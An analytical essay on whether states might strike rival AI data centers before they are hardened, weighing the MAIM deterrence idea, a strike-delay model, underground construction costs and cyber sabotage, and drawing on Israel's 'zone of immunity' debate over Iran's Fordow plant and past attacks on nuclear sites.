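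Other evidence suggests that beliefs about the value of developing AGI first affect what people are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the US government on how to respond to AGI's development. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of their advice. Even so, such haste would be especially dangerous when a rival's project was about to become too well protected to attack, because officials might have little time to check whether a bunker was what it seemed.

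China's state-run Global Times responded with a hostile editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and reminds readers that both countries are nuclear powers. An editorial is not a statement of government policy, but the reminder was presumably meant to make an attack look riskier.

Chinese planners could also respond to the report by burying data centers, since an American think tank has publicly discussed bombing them. If American planners thought the digging was preparation for a breakout, they would have a stronger reason to attack. Both countries would then be in more danger, even though each government had reacted sensibly to the other.

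### Should states agree not to fortify?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to avoid this trap by agreeing not to fortify their AI projects. They warn that even rumours of fortification could cause fear. In the model, a rumour would have to be quite convincing to cause an attack, because the rival should attack only if it is almost 80% sure that the owner is building a bunker that will make later attacks useless. But the threshold falls if the rival already thinks a breakout is likely, and the owner may not know what the rival thinks.

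Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows how badly an AI project's owner could misjudge a rival's willingness to attack. Russian leaders refused to compromise in 1903 because they thought Japan would not dare attack. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of victory if Japan attacked immediately, and the government chose war. Japan could hardly have corrected Russia's mistake by revealing its plans, because that would have made them less likely to succeed.

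Similarly, a state that has secretly gained access to a rival's data center could reveal that access to prove it can stop the project, but the owner would then shut it out. The state therefore has reason to keep the access secret, and the owner may harden its site without realising how close the state is to using it.

Whether a government should follow the advice to leave its AI project exposed depends on whether it accepts MAIM as a description of how states behave. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates this description from the recommendations that follow from it. If a government thinks its rivals will only spy on its project, leaving the site exposed makes theft easier without making the project safer. If it thinks they will attack whatever it does, it has strong reason to move the project underground. Leaving the site exposed makes sense only if rivals would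 attack a project that was becoming immune to attack but tolerate one that stayed vulnerable.

Proponents of MAIM compare an agreement not to fortify AI projects with the ABM Treaty. The comparison is right in one important respect, because a nationwide missile defence and a bunker for AI chips would each free its owner from a threat that had restrained it. A rival might therefore want to attack before the protection was ready.

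But the treaty preserved each side's ability to strike back, whereas an agreement not to fortify AI projects would preserve each side's ability to strike first, which Wohlstetter and Schelling considered the main danger. Each government would have to trust its rival to strike only against a breakout, even though the rival might also be tempted to strike just to catch up.

The treaty's history also offers little evidence about what happens when one side tries to escape from such a threat, because neither side was ever about to lose its ability to strike. In 1972 neither superpower was close to building a defence that could stop a full-scale attack. Russia did not attack when the United States withdrew from the treaty thirty years later, but the defences the Americans planned were far too small to stop most of its missiles.

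An agreement not to fortify would still be easier to enforce than a promise not to attempt a breakout. If the rival caught the owner digging, it could still attack, and this threat would give the owner a reason to comply. Once the bunker was finished, the rival could no longer use that threat to enforce a promise of restraint. The agreement would therefore have to cover the first stages of construction. If it banned only completed bunkers, the owner could legally dig until the site was nearly immune to attack, and the rival might be unable to respond by the time the owner broke the rule.

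## How exposed are AI projects today, and what would protection change?

Hardening changes a rival's choices only if an attack would otherwise work. An attack on a single data center probably would work, but a country's whole AI effort is much harder to stop because the country can build more data centers and make better use of whatever survives.

### Large and mostly easy to find

The largest sites are growing so fast that their ranking keeps changing. In Epoch AI's more recent figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis leads with 1,246 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware, ahead of New Carlisle. The chips at Colossus 2 match the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia processor analysts use as a standard unit of AI computing. The 99 sites in the database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest account for 28% of that.

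Epoch AI's staff, working from public evidence, can often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside it. A government with its own satellites and spies should be able to do better.

But public data on AI sites is incomplete. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites. Only three of those were in China, which Globaïa's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The large Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a small fraction of Colossus 2's. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more while concealing both its strengths and its weaknesses. An attacker would then have fewer targets but be less certain about them.

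An attacker can know where a building is without knowing what its computers are doing, so it could destroy the building it targeted and still miss the training run it was worried about.

Few data centers have any protection against bombs. The usual fences, guards and motion detectors keep out intruders but do not necessarily stop an airstrike, according to Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data*. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports new interest in underground data centers after this year's drone strikes on Amazon's sites.

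### What bombing the computers would achieve

A model published in July 2026 estimates how long military strikes on AI computing would delay superintelligence. It measures progress in effective computing, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much training to reach the same performance, each chip provides twice as much effective computing. The attacker aims to stop the defender from reaching the effective computing needed for a particular AI system, such as one that matches the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence.

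The model uses a forecast by Romeo Dean for the growth of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI's data for how each country's chips are spread among sites. It puts China's share of the world's computing at about 14%, falling to 9% by the time of an attack, on the assumption that importing, smuggling and renting chips will become harder. Another model, from the AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly more computing leads to better algorithms. The calculation then removes some of the defender's computing and compares the dates with and without the attack.

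| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centers | 50 to 90% of existing computing | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against the supply chain | The leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but the attack must come early |
| Medium | Data centers and chip factories together | A similar peak delay, but later attacks remain useful |
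| Maximal | The same, then 90% of new computing every month | Much longer delays |

Destroying 90% of a country's AI computing would achieve little if the country were adding new computing quickly. In an example with invented numbers, a country has 100 units of computing and doubles its total every year. Factories deliver 100 new units in the first year and 200 in the second, for a total of 400. If an attack destroys 90 of the original units, the country still has 310 after two years. That puts it about four months behind, the time it would normally take to grow from 310 to 400.

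Suppose the attacker leaves the data centers alone and prevents 90% of new production. The country then has 130 units after two years and is about 19 months behind. The attacker also has fewer targets to hit, because fewer than about ten factories make and package the most advanced chips. But the attack has to come early, because by the time AI systems are so powerful that a government decides it should attack, its rival will probably have installed most of the chips it needs.

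According to the model, an attack can be thought of as a delay of roughly one to five years. Even by a conservative count, there are several dozen targets, some of which would need more than one hit. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

The defender can also recover by pooling its surviving computers. In the model, the government takes nine-tenths of them, and of any built later, and gives them to the leading AI company to use only for research. Suppose that company originally had 20 of the country's 100 units of computing and, as the model assumes, used 37% of them to serve customers, leaving about 13 for research. If an attack destroyed 90% of the country's computing, pooling would still give the company 9 units for research. If the attack destroyed only half, the company would have 45, more than three times what it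 had for research before the attack.

With the model's own figures, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. An attack on the supply chain alone could even speed up the leading project if it frightened the government into pooling. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of pooling, since older chips scattered across many sites are less useful for training than the same number in one place.

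### How far to trust the model

Some of the model's assumptions favour the attacker. The share of computing destroyed is an input, so the model does not account for whether the missiles would get through. China would find such an attack especially difficult, because it would have more targets to hit than the United States would and much less ability to strike across an ocean. It would also damage its own AI industry by destroying the Taiwanese factories that make many of its chips.

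Other assumptions favour the defender. The model assumes that construction continues as planned after an attack, but investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centers. It also covers only attacks on computing, not attacks on staff or most forms of cyber sabotage. An attacker who combined all of these might gain more time.

The biggest uncertainty is probably the speed of software progress. The model assumes that AI will increasingly accelerate AI research, so that better algorithms soon make up for lost chips. If research speeds up less than this, destroying data centers could cause longer delays. Still, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also doubts that sabotage can deny progress, and the model would have to be far off for sabotage to stop progress permanently rather than delay it by a few years.

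This weakens the closing-window argument. If an attack delays the threat by only a few years, the rival has to use that time to catch up or negotiate. The model's author doubts that the time would help much, because the victim would probably respond by dispersing its work into hardened sites under military control, so the attack could cause the hardening it was meant to prevent.

A bunker for data centers would do little against an early attack on chip factories. It would matter more later, when the defender has installed most of its chips and those chips are the main target left. In the model, a late attack can delay the project by three years at most but can't stop it, so a finished bunker would only deny the rival those few years of delay.

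Even a small bunker could limit the damage from an attack. The more computing a project has already lost, the more each further loss slows its research, so an attacker gains most from destroying the last few sites. A project that kept a tenth of its computing safely underground would deny the attacker that gain.

### The cost of going underground

MAIM's proponents estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Other evidence supports the direction of these estimates more than their size. Semafor and Miller both describe underground sites as expensive, but existing bunkers are a small, specialised business, so we can infer little from them about a site that uses as much power as a city.

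The $300 billion estimate looks high for a single site. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists two of OpenAI's planned Stargate sites, both above ground, at about $60 billion each. If half of that pays for chips and servers, which cost the same underground, everything else would have to cost nine times as much for the total to reach $300 billion. That is possible for a cavern deep in rock, but the estimate is easier to believe if it covers several sites.

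The construction estimate depends on which baseline build time you multiply. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that SpaceX built one large facility in about five months and hopes to finish another in four, while most competitors struggle to finish in 8 to 12. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a data center's shell in most American markets.

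| Builder | Time above ground | Time underground, at three to five times |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's fastest projects | 4–5 months | 1–2 years |
| Other fast builders | 8–12 months | 2–5 years |
| Most American markets (shell only) | 18–24 months | 4.5–10 years |

The top row is almost certainly too optimistic. SpaceX has saved time by putting up frames and roofs simultaneously, which doesn't speed up tunneling. But Lovely reports that American data centers wait an average of four years for a power supply. An owner could dig during that wait, so burial would add much less to the total time.

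Burying the chips would not protect everything they need to run. A site the size of Colossus 2 has to release more than a gigawatt of heat, and it also needs power lines unless it has its own underground power station. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could still bomb the cooling equipment at the surface. The owner would lose weeks or months of work but keep its most valuable hardware.

### Would a bunker be ready in time?

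If one of the faster builders started digging at the end of 2026, its bunker would open between late 2028 and late 2031, judging by the table. If Epoch AI's record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would be about 11 times as powerful after two years and 380 times after five.

The trend will probably slow, since the sites now planned fall well short of it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s in late 2028, about three and a half times that of Colossus 2 now. A bunker that opened then with the same chips as Colossus 2 would already be far behind.

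But slow construction need not make the bunker obsolete, because the owner would fill it with the newest chips. The New Mexico site should get about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does today. With chips that efficient, a bunker with Colossus 2's present power supply would hold the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s, or 70% of the New Mexico total.

The more serious problem is that the decisive AI work could happen before a bunker is finished. If AI systems took over AI research in 2028, a bunker due in 2031 would have alarmed its owner's rivals for years without protecting that work. A government that expects superintelligence within three years therefore has little reason to start digging. If it expects superintelligence in fifteen years, it has time to build a bunker, but its rivals would also have less reason to attack soon. Burial looks most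 useful, and most provocative, if superintelligence is perhaps five to ten years away.

Slow construction also prolongs the danger. If the digging takes five years instead of one, the rival has more time to talk to the project's owner but also more chances to panic.

AI projects could also become less vulnerable without moving underground. As a country adds data centers, an attacker has to destroy more of them for the same effect, and better algorithms let the remaining ones do more. A project that can replace a data center in five months is also fairly survivable, even if none of its buildings are hardened. Replacing one that quickly requires spare chips and electrical equipment, which may be hard to buy during a war.

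Growth of this kind may be less dangerous than a bunker because it is gradual, so the project doesn't become safe on any particular date. But a rival that understood the strike model would still know that its best chance to attack was early, before it had good evidence that an attack was necessary.

### Sabotage by computer

*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) describes an assessment by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The firm spent a year on the research and visited a major company's data center with former special forces personnel who specialise in cyber-espionage. It concluded that all of today's top AI data centers were vulnerable to model theft and cheap sabotage. One possible attack, omitted from the public version of the assessment, might cost $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion site for six months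 to a year.

Difficulty getting replacement parts could make the damage last longer. China makes most or all of the world's supply of some critical components, and many have waiting lists of several years. Gladstone expects China to hold back deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

These claims are hard to check because the most alarming details are secret and much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders. OpenAI replied that the claims about its security appeared outdated. But Greg Allen, an AI expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also thought Chinese attackers had a clear advantage over American AI companies. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, though the ability to steal a model is only indirect evidence about sabotage.

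Companies have been slow to fix these problems partly because security takes time and money. According to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, a lab that protects itself against the best state hackers risks falling behind its competitors. The paper proposes that the government offer help with power and permits in return for better security. Gladstone co-author Edouard Harris also warns that owners may be unable to upgrade dozens of existing sites to the level required. If he is right, serious computer security has to be designed into the building from the start, and a rival might see it coming years in advance.

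AI systems became much more capable hackers in 2026. This helps attackers search for weaknesses, but it also lets defenders find and repair them first. The country with the best AI has an advantage in both attack and defense. Its companies can use a new model to secure their own systems before anyone else has one as good, and its intelligence agencies can use the same model against rivals.

Improved AI hacking may therefore protect the leader's project and expose the follower's. MAIM depends on the reverse, because it mainly requires the follower to be able to stop the leader. The leader's advantage is incomplete, because finding a flaw in a cooling or power system is quicker than replacing the equipment, so the leader could know about a weakness for months and still be open to attack.

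Better hacking tools also give a rival more reason to attack before the owner's security improves. If AI raised the chance of success in the earlier cyberattack example from 40% to 60%, the expected loss from attacking would fall from 23 to 17. But the owner usually fixes a weakness once an attack exposes it, so a rival that attacks early may give up an option it will need more later. The rival also has less reason to hurry if it expects its own AI systems to keep finding new ways in.

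## What did Israel's "zone of immunity" argument claim, and was it right?

The closest thing to a real test of the closing-window argument is the case of Iran. Iran moved part of its nuclear programme into a mountain, and Israel's defence minister warned publicly that an attack would soon be pointless. Israel did not attack then. Thirteen years later it went to war over the programme, and the United States bombed the mountain site.

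### A plant inside a mountain

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that proportion, usually with fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Power stations need about 3 to 5% and bombs about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so an enrichment plant is an obvious target for anyone trying to keep a country from building a bomb.

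In September 2009 President Barack Obama revealed that Iran had secretly been building an enrichment plant near the village of Fordow, outside Qom. Its centrifuge halls lie deep inside a mountain. Ronen Bergman's *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (New York Times, 2012) gives an Israeli intelligence estimate of 220 feet, or 67 metres, while Katz's *Barak: Iran's nuclear program nearing 'immunity zone'* puts the depth at close to 100 metres. Israeli intelligence thought even the most advanced American bunker-busting bombs could not reach the halls. Iran had a larger plant at Natanz, but Fordow had the best chance of surviving a war.

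### Barak's deadline

In November 2011 Ehud Barak told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2011) that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's programme. By spreading the work over more sites and adding spare capacity, Iran was gradually entering what he called a zone of immunity. When Zakaria asked if he meant a point of no return, Barak replied that he did not mean Iran would have a nuclear device by then. His deadline was the date when the programme would be too well protected for action against it to be practical, and a bomb might come much later.

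An extract from his memoir, published by Tablet, defines the zone more exactly. It begins when an Israeli attack would do too little damage, and cause too little delay, to justify its risks. Iran could therefore enter the zone even if Fordow could still be destroyed. A change in the risks could also move the zone, even if Iran dug no deeper.

Barak worried about this date because he expected Iran to wait for it. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as accepting that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb. Barak thought Khamenei wanted to build up his uranium, centrifuges and protected sites first, so that Israel could no longer stop him when he gave the order. If Barak was right, Israel would be too late if it waited for proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The attack he had in mind was therefore preventive, although newspapers often called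 it pre-emptive.

Barak also had an answer to the objection that bombing only delays the programme. In mid-2010 Israeli experts estimated that a strike would set Iran back by several years. He thought that delay might be enough to end the programme, because Iran would know that Israel could always attack again. Once Iran entered the zone of immunity, Israel would lose the option of later strikes as well as the first.

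Barak told The New York Times that before attacking, Israel would also need at least tacit American support and would need to have run out of other ways to stop Iran, so the argument did not mean that Israel should attack as soon as it could.

### Israel's clock and America's

Burying a site in a mountain protects it from some attackers sooner than others. Israel lacked the heavy bombs that might reach Fordow and the aircraft to carry them. In January 2012, according to The New York Times, Israel estimated that Iran would be able to withstand an Israeli attack in nine months and an American one in 15 months.

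A stronger attacker can use the extra time to learn more. The United States could wait to see whether sanctions worked, or whether Iran tried to build a bomb at all. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman 2018) explains that Israel and the United States also had different red lines. Israel's was Iran having a protected programme that could produce a bomb quickly, while Obama's was Iran actually trying to produce one. An Israeli intelligence source complained to Bergman that he could not understand a plan to stop the Iranians "after they are already there".

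Obama made the American case to Barak with a story about a school bully. Barak could fight the bully in the morning and perhaps give him a black eye, or wait for a bigger friend who would arrive in the afternoon and could knock him out. Barak answered that Israel could not be sure the friend would come, and that by the afternoon it would be too weak to give the bully even a black eye. He believed Obama was sincere, but told him that "there are no future contracts in statesmanship". Common Dreams (2012) quotes a senior Israeli official who made the same point that August, saying that an American president could not commit himself to a decision he would have to make six months later.

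This is Powell's commitment problem again, but between friends, since Barak's ally could not make a binding promise to attack.

American officials also doubted that an Israeli strike would achieve much. General Martin Dempsey, the most senior American officer, said it would delay Iran's programme but probably not destroy it. Obama thought it would damage the coalition he had assembled to put economic pressure on Iran. The Pentagon hurried to improve its largest penetrating bomb. Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, cited the weapon to reassure Barak that the United States could seriously damage Iran's enrichment plants.

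Barak accepts in his memoir that by 2012 the Americans could have set Iran's nuclear program back by years in a few hours. That is hard to reconcile with his warning in January 2012 that a surgical strike would soon fail even if the United States carried it out. He may have changed his mind during the year. But Sobelman shows that Israel was deliberately creating a war scare to get tougher sanctions and a firmer American commitment, and it suited that purpose to say that time was running out for the United States as well as Israel. Barak's public statements are therefore uncertain evidence of what he believed.

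### The dissent in Israel

Many of the people who would have planned or carried out the attack opposed it. Meir Dagan, who had recently led the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, called it a "foolish idea". He thought Israel could delay the programme only temporarily, and expected a war with Hezbollah and Hamas in which missiles would fall on Israeli cities. Sherwood (2012) reports in *Ehud Barak Restates Case for Military Strike on Iran!* that Yuval Diskin, a former head of the domestic security service, accused political leaders of misleading the public about the consequences.

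Estimates of how much time an attack would gain varied widely. Israel's military planners hoped for three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a veteran Mossad officer and former minister, told Bergman that it would not gain even three months, because Israel would hit only the tunnel entrances and Iran would rebuild them. He had given the cabinet similar advice in 2006. If Eitan was right, Israel had already lost the ability to delay Iran's program meaningfully by the time Barak began warning that it would.

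Dan Meridor, the intelligence minister, feared that an attack would make Iran try harder to get a bomb, with self-defence as its excuse. Barak took such political objections seriously, but he was much angrier with Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, who told ministers in November 2010 that the plan had not yet reached "the threshold of operational capability". Barak, a former chief of staff himself, thought this was wrong. But the ministers had agreed to rely on their commanders' professional judgment, so Ashkenazi's assessment ruled out an attack for the time being.

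### No attack in 2012

By early 2012, well-informed people expected a strike. Panetta saw a "strong likelihood" that Israel would attack before June, and Bergman concluded that it would attack that year. The Mossad and the army had orders to be ready within 15 days. American officials visited Israel about every two weeks, partly because they thought Israel would not start a war while the vice president was on his way there.

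In September Barak told Obama's confidant Rahm Emanuel that he no longer favoured an attack. Later that month Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran would reach the critical stage the following spring or summer, which removed the immediate threat of an attack.

Barak's public explanation was that Iran had set aside some of its enriched uranium. According to JCPA, an Israeli research institute, Iran had taken 98 kg out of its stock of uranium enriched to 20%, leaving 91 kg, when it needed about 225 kg for a first bomb. Barak said this put off "the moment of truth" by eight to ten months.

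But his original deadline depended on how well Iran's facilities were protected, and using up uranium did not make Fordow easier to bomb. If the zone of immunity had been as decisive as he had said, the smaller stockpile would have been a poor reason to wait. American opposition and the lack of a reliable majority among Israel's senior ministers seem more likely explanations. Israel may also never have meant to attack. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, had doubts throughout. Barak later said that the preparations were all real, "which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it".

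### Did the threat help diplomacy?

The United States and Europe imposed much harsher sanctions during the war scare, including penalties on Iran's central bank and a European ban on Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by 60%. In March 2013 American and Iranian officials set up a lasting secret channel through Oman, and in 2015 Iran and six world powers reached a nuclear agreement.

Good testimony suggests that Israel's threat to attack contributed to both the sanctions and the talks with Iran. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state who helped start the secret talks, told Sobelman that Obama would have imposed the sanctions without the threat, but perhaps a year or so later. American officials used the prospect of an Israeli attack to persuade China, India and others to buy less Iranian oil. Burns also said that the Israeli preparations made the administration more interested in talking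 to Iran. Dagan, who had opposed an attack, agreed that Netanyahu's threats had pushed the Americans towards an agreement.

The threat cannot explain all of it. Obama had written to Khamenei in 2009, long before Barak announced his deadline, and Oman was already trying to bring the two governments together. In June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned for better relations with the West. The evidence supports Burns's claim that the threat sped up sanctions and talks, but it does not show whether Iran would have refused an agreement without the threat. Netanyahu, who had wanted a firmer threat of force, called the agreement a "historic mistake".

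The agreement stopped enrichment at Fordow, which an Israeli attack probably could not have done. Iran promised not to enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material there for 15 years, and it removed most of the centrifuges. But the halls inside the mountain remained, and after the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began enriching uranium there again in November 2019. Three years later it was enriching to 60%, most of the way to the level needed for a bomb.

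### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz enrichment plant. The day before, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it.

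An attack had become less risky for Israel since 2012, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2024. By Barak's definition, this could bring a target back out of the zone of immunity, since a shorter delay would now justify the risk.

Fordow was still beyond Israel's reach. On 19 June the White House said President Donald Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war. Three days later American B-2 bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound penetrating bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. In 2012 some American analysts had feared that Israel would start a war and that the United States would be "sucked into finishing the job". Much the same happened in 2025, although Trump joined by choice.

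Trump immediately said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A leaked report from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, but the Pentagon later put the delay at about two years. Israeli intelligence thought the sites were damaged but not destroyed. Iran first called the damage superficial, then admitted it was serious.

The assessments disagree partly because they emphasise different parts of the programme. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* examines each step needed to make a bomb. It concludes that the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges working at Natanz and Fordow, along with Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. But nearly 4,000 more centrifuges were not running at the time and may be usable. The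 stock of highly enriched uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment, is largely intact but trapped underground.

Most of that uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. WSOC-TV's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* describes a satellite picture taken on 9 June 2025, four days before the war, that shows a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel there. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, believed in April 2026 that the uranium had not moved since.

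### The fighting of 2026

The strikes did not settle the dispute for long. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, after a third round of talks ended in Geneva without agreement. In early March Israel bombed Minzadehei, a secret underground site near Tehran. According to the Israeli army, as reported in the Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show 'significant' renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026), Iran had moved much of its nuclear work there after the previous war, and Israel found the site by following the scientists. A truce in April ended most of the fighting between Israel and Iran, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in the Gulf in mid-November.

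Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 they still had no access to Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan and could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was. Iran says they cannot return while the American military threat remains, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

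The enrichment plants still appear to be out of action, from what outsiders can see. Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching uranium because the plants had been attacked. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities. However, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that studies satellite images, reports rebuilding elsewhere, including at Minzadehei, and rapid work on a new underground site whose purpose is unclear.

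If Fordow has produced nothing for 17 months, the leaked estimate of a few months was probably too low for that plant. But Iran may also have decided not to rebuild where the Americans could bomb it again, and another war interrupted whatever it was planning, so the delay isn't due to the damage alone. The delay to the whole programme could be shorter, because Iran might need only a small hidden plant to turn its 60% uranium into material for a bomb.

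### Did the window close when Barak said?

Barak's deadlines and the published Israeli estimates did not agree with one another:

| Date of the estimate | Whose attack | When it would stop being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Anyone's | Between May and August 2012 |
| January 2012 | Israel's | About October 2012 |
| January 2012 | America's | About April 2013 |

The date was almost certainly wrong for the United States. Barak seemed to have abandoned it by April 2015. The Algemeiner's *Former Israeli PM Barak Compares Attack on Iran Nuclear Program to Killing* (2015) quotes him saying that an operation to eliminate the programme would take "a fraction of one night". He was probably talking about an American attack, since he was objecting to the Obama administration's use of the word "war". Ten years later, the United States bombed Fordow in less than half an hour and apparently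 stopped enrichment there.

Barak was pessimistic again by the first day of the 2025 war. In an interview that day, quoted in Leaders MENA's *New Deal or Full-Scale War Can Halt Iran's Nuclear Progress* (2025), he said that Israel alone could delay Iran by perhaps a month, and even the United States by no more than a few months. Someone who thinks the strikes gained too little to justify the wars could still say that Iran had reached immunity, as Barak defined it, against everyone.

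The Israeli date is harder to judge because Israel never tested it. In 2025 Israel left Fordow's centrifuge halls to American bombers, which fits Barak's claim that Iran would become too well protected for Israel to strike alone. But Iran had thirteen more years to expand its programme, so this doesn't show that the window closed in 2012. It could have closed years later, or before Barak mentioned it, as Eitan believed.

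### What burial changed

Nobody bombed Fordow for more than fifteen years after Obama revealed it. Israel did not bomb the exposed buildings at Natanz or Isfahan during those years either, so Fordow's location inside a mountain does not fully explain the restraint. American opposition, sabotage and the 2015 agreement all help to explain it. Burying Fordow may still have protected the exposed sites indirectly, since there was less point in destroying them if Fordow would survive.

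Burial had a clearer effect on who attacked and with what weapons. Israel could destroy the above-ground buildings at Natanz by itself, but attacking Fordow took the world's largest conventional penetrating bombs and a decision by an American president. This gave the United States something close to a veto over any attack that could stop enrichment, and it used that power for years to restrain Israel. When a president was willing to attack, Israel's dependence on the United States brought the Americans into the war.

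As far as anyone can tell, burying Fordow's centrifuges did not protect them, but tunnels probably did protect the enriched uranium. The uranium had taken years to enrich and was compact enough to move by truck. The closest equivalent in an AI project would be the model weights, which are even easier to move.

The case only weakly supports the claim that a closing window causes an attack. Israel believed it was running out of time and had a plan to attack, but it chose to threaten and bargain instead. However, it had a stronger ally with more time, which could promise to act later and press Israel to wait. China would have no such ally if it were losing its ability to stop an American AI project, and neither would the United States if the roles were reversed. On the other hand, both countries could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

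## Have hardened nuclear sites been attacked more or less often than exposed ones?

Iran is only one case. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. He also describes plans that were never carried out. Very few of the targets were underground, so the record is better evidence about why states attack nuclear programmes than about the effect of burying them.

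The table lists the best-known cases, plus three sites inside mountains for comparison. The second column is only a rough classification.

| Site | Exposed or protected | Attack considered | Attack made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's plants, 1963–64 | Exposed | By the United States | No | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| China's plants, 1969 | Exposed | By the Soviet Union | No | China kept its weapons |
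| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Exposed | By Israel and Iran | By Iran in 1980 and Israel in 1981 | Minor damage, then destruction |
| Kahuta enrichment plant, Pakistan, 1982–87 | Mostly exposed, with air defences | By India | No | Pakistan built a bomb |
| Iraqi sites, 1991 | Mostly exposed, some secret | By the United States | By the United States | Heavy damage to some sites, none to others |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1994 | Exposed | By the United States | No | A deal ended the crisis for some years |
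| al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Exposed, but disguised | By Israel and the United States | By Israel | Heavy damage, and Syria cleared the site |
| Krasnoyarsk reactors, Soviet Union | Inside a mountain | No known preventive plan | No | Made plutonium for decades |
| Fuling reactor, China | Inside a mountain | No known preventive plan | No | China abandoned it unfinished |
| Fordow, Iran | Inside a mountain | By Israel and the United States | By the United States in 2025 | Apparently out of action |

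The record gives little evidence that burying a site makes an attack less likely. If we count China's programme once, states attacked three of the six exposed targets and one of the three mountain sites. But if we add Minzadehei, the underground site near Tehran that Israel bombed in 2026, they attacked two of the four underground sites, the same rate as for exposed targets.

The Soviet and Chinese plants are weak evidence for another reason. Both countries already had nuclear weapons when they started digging (the Soviet Union around 1950, China in the late 1960s), so an enemy would have had good reason not to attack the plants even if they had been above ground.

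### Why exposed sites survived

Many governments that could have bombed an exposed site decided against it because they feared the consequences. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. According to Fuhrmann, it held back partly because of the military consequences it expected. The United States held back from attacking Yongbyon in 1994 for the same reason, although William Perry, then the defense secretary, later said that officials had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

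India came closer to attacking Kahuta. Indira Gandhi considered a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and approved plans for a strike that India called off at the last minute. Her son Rajiv revived the idea in 1986–87. Indian officials feared other countries would condemn India. They may also have worried about their own reactors, since Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during the 1984 crisis.

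Two allies, the United States and Israel, made different decisions about the same exposed building at Al-Kibar. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused severe blowback. Israel then bombed it alone, and few leaders complained.

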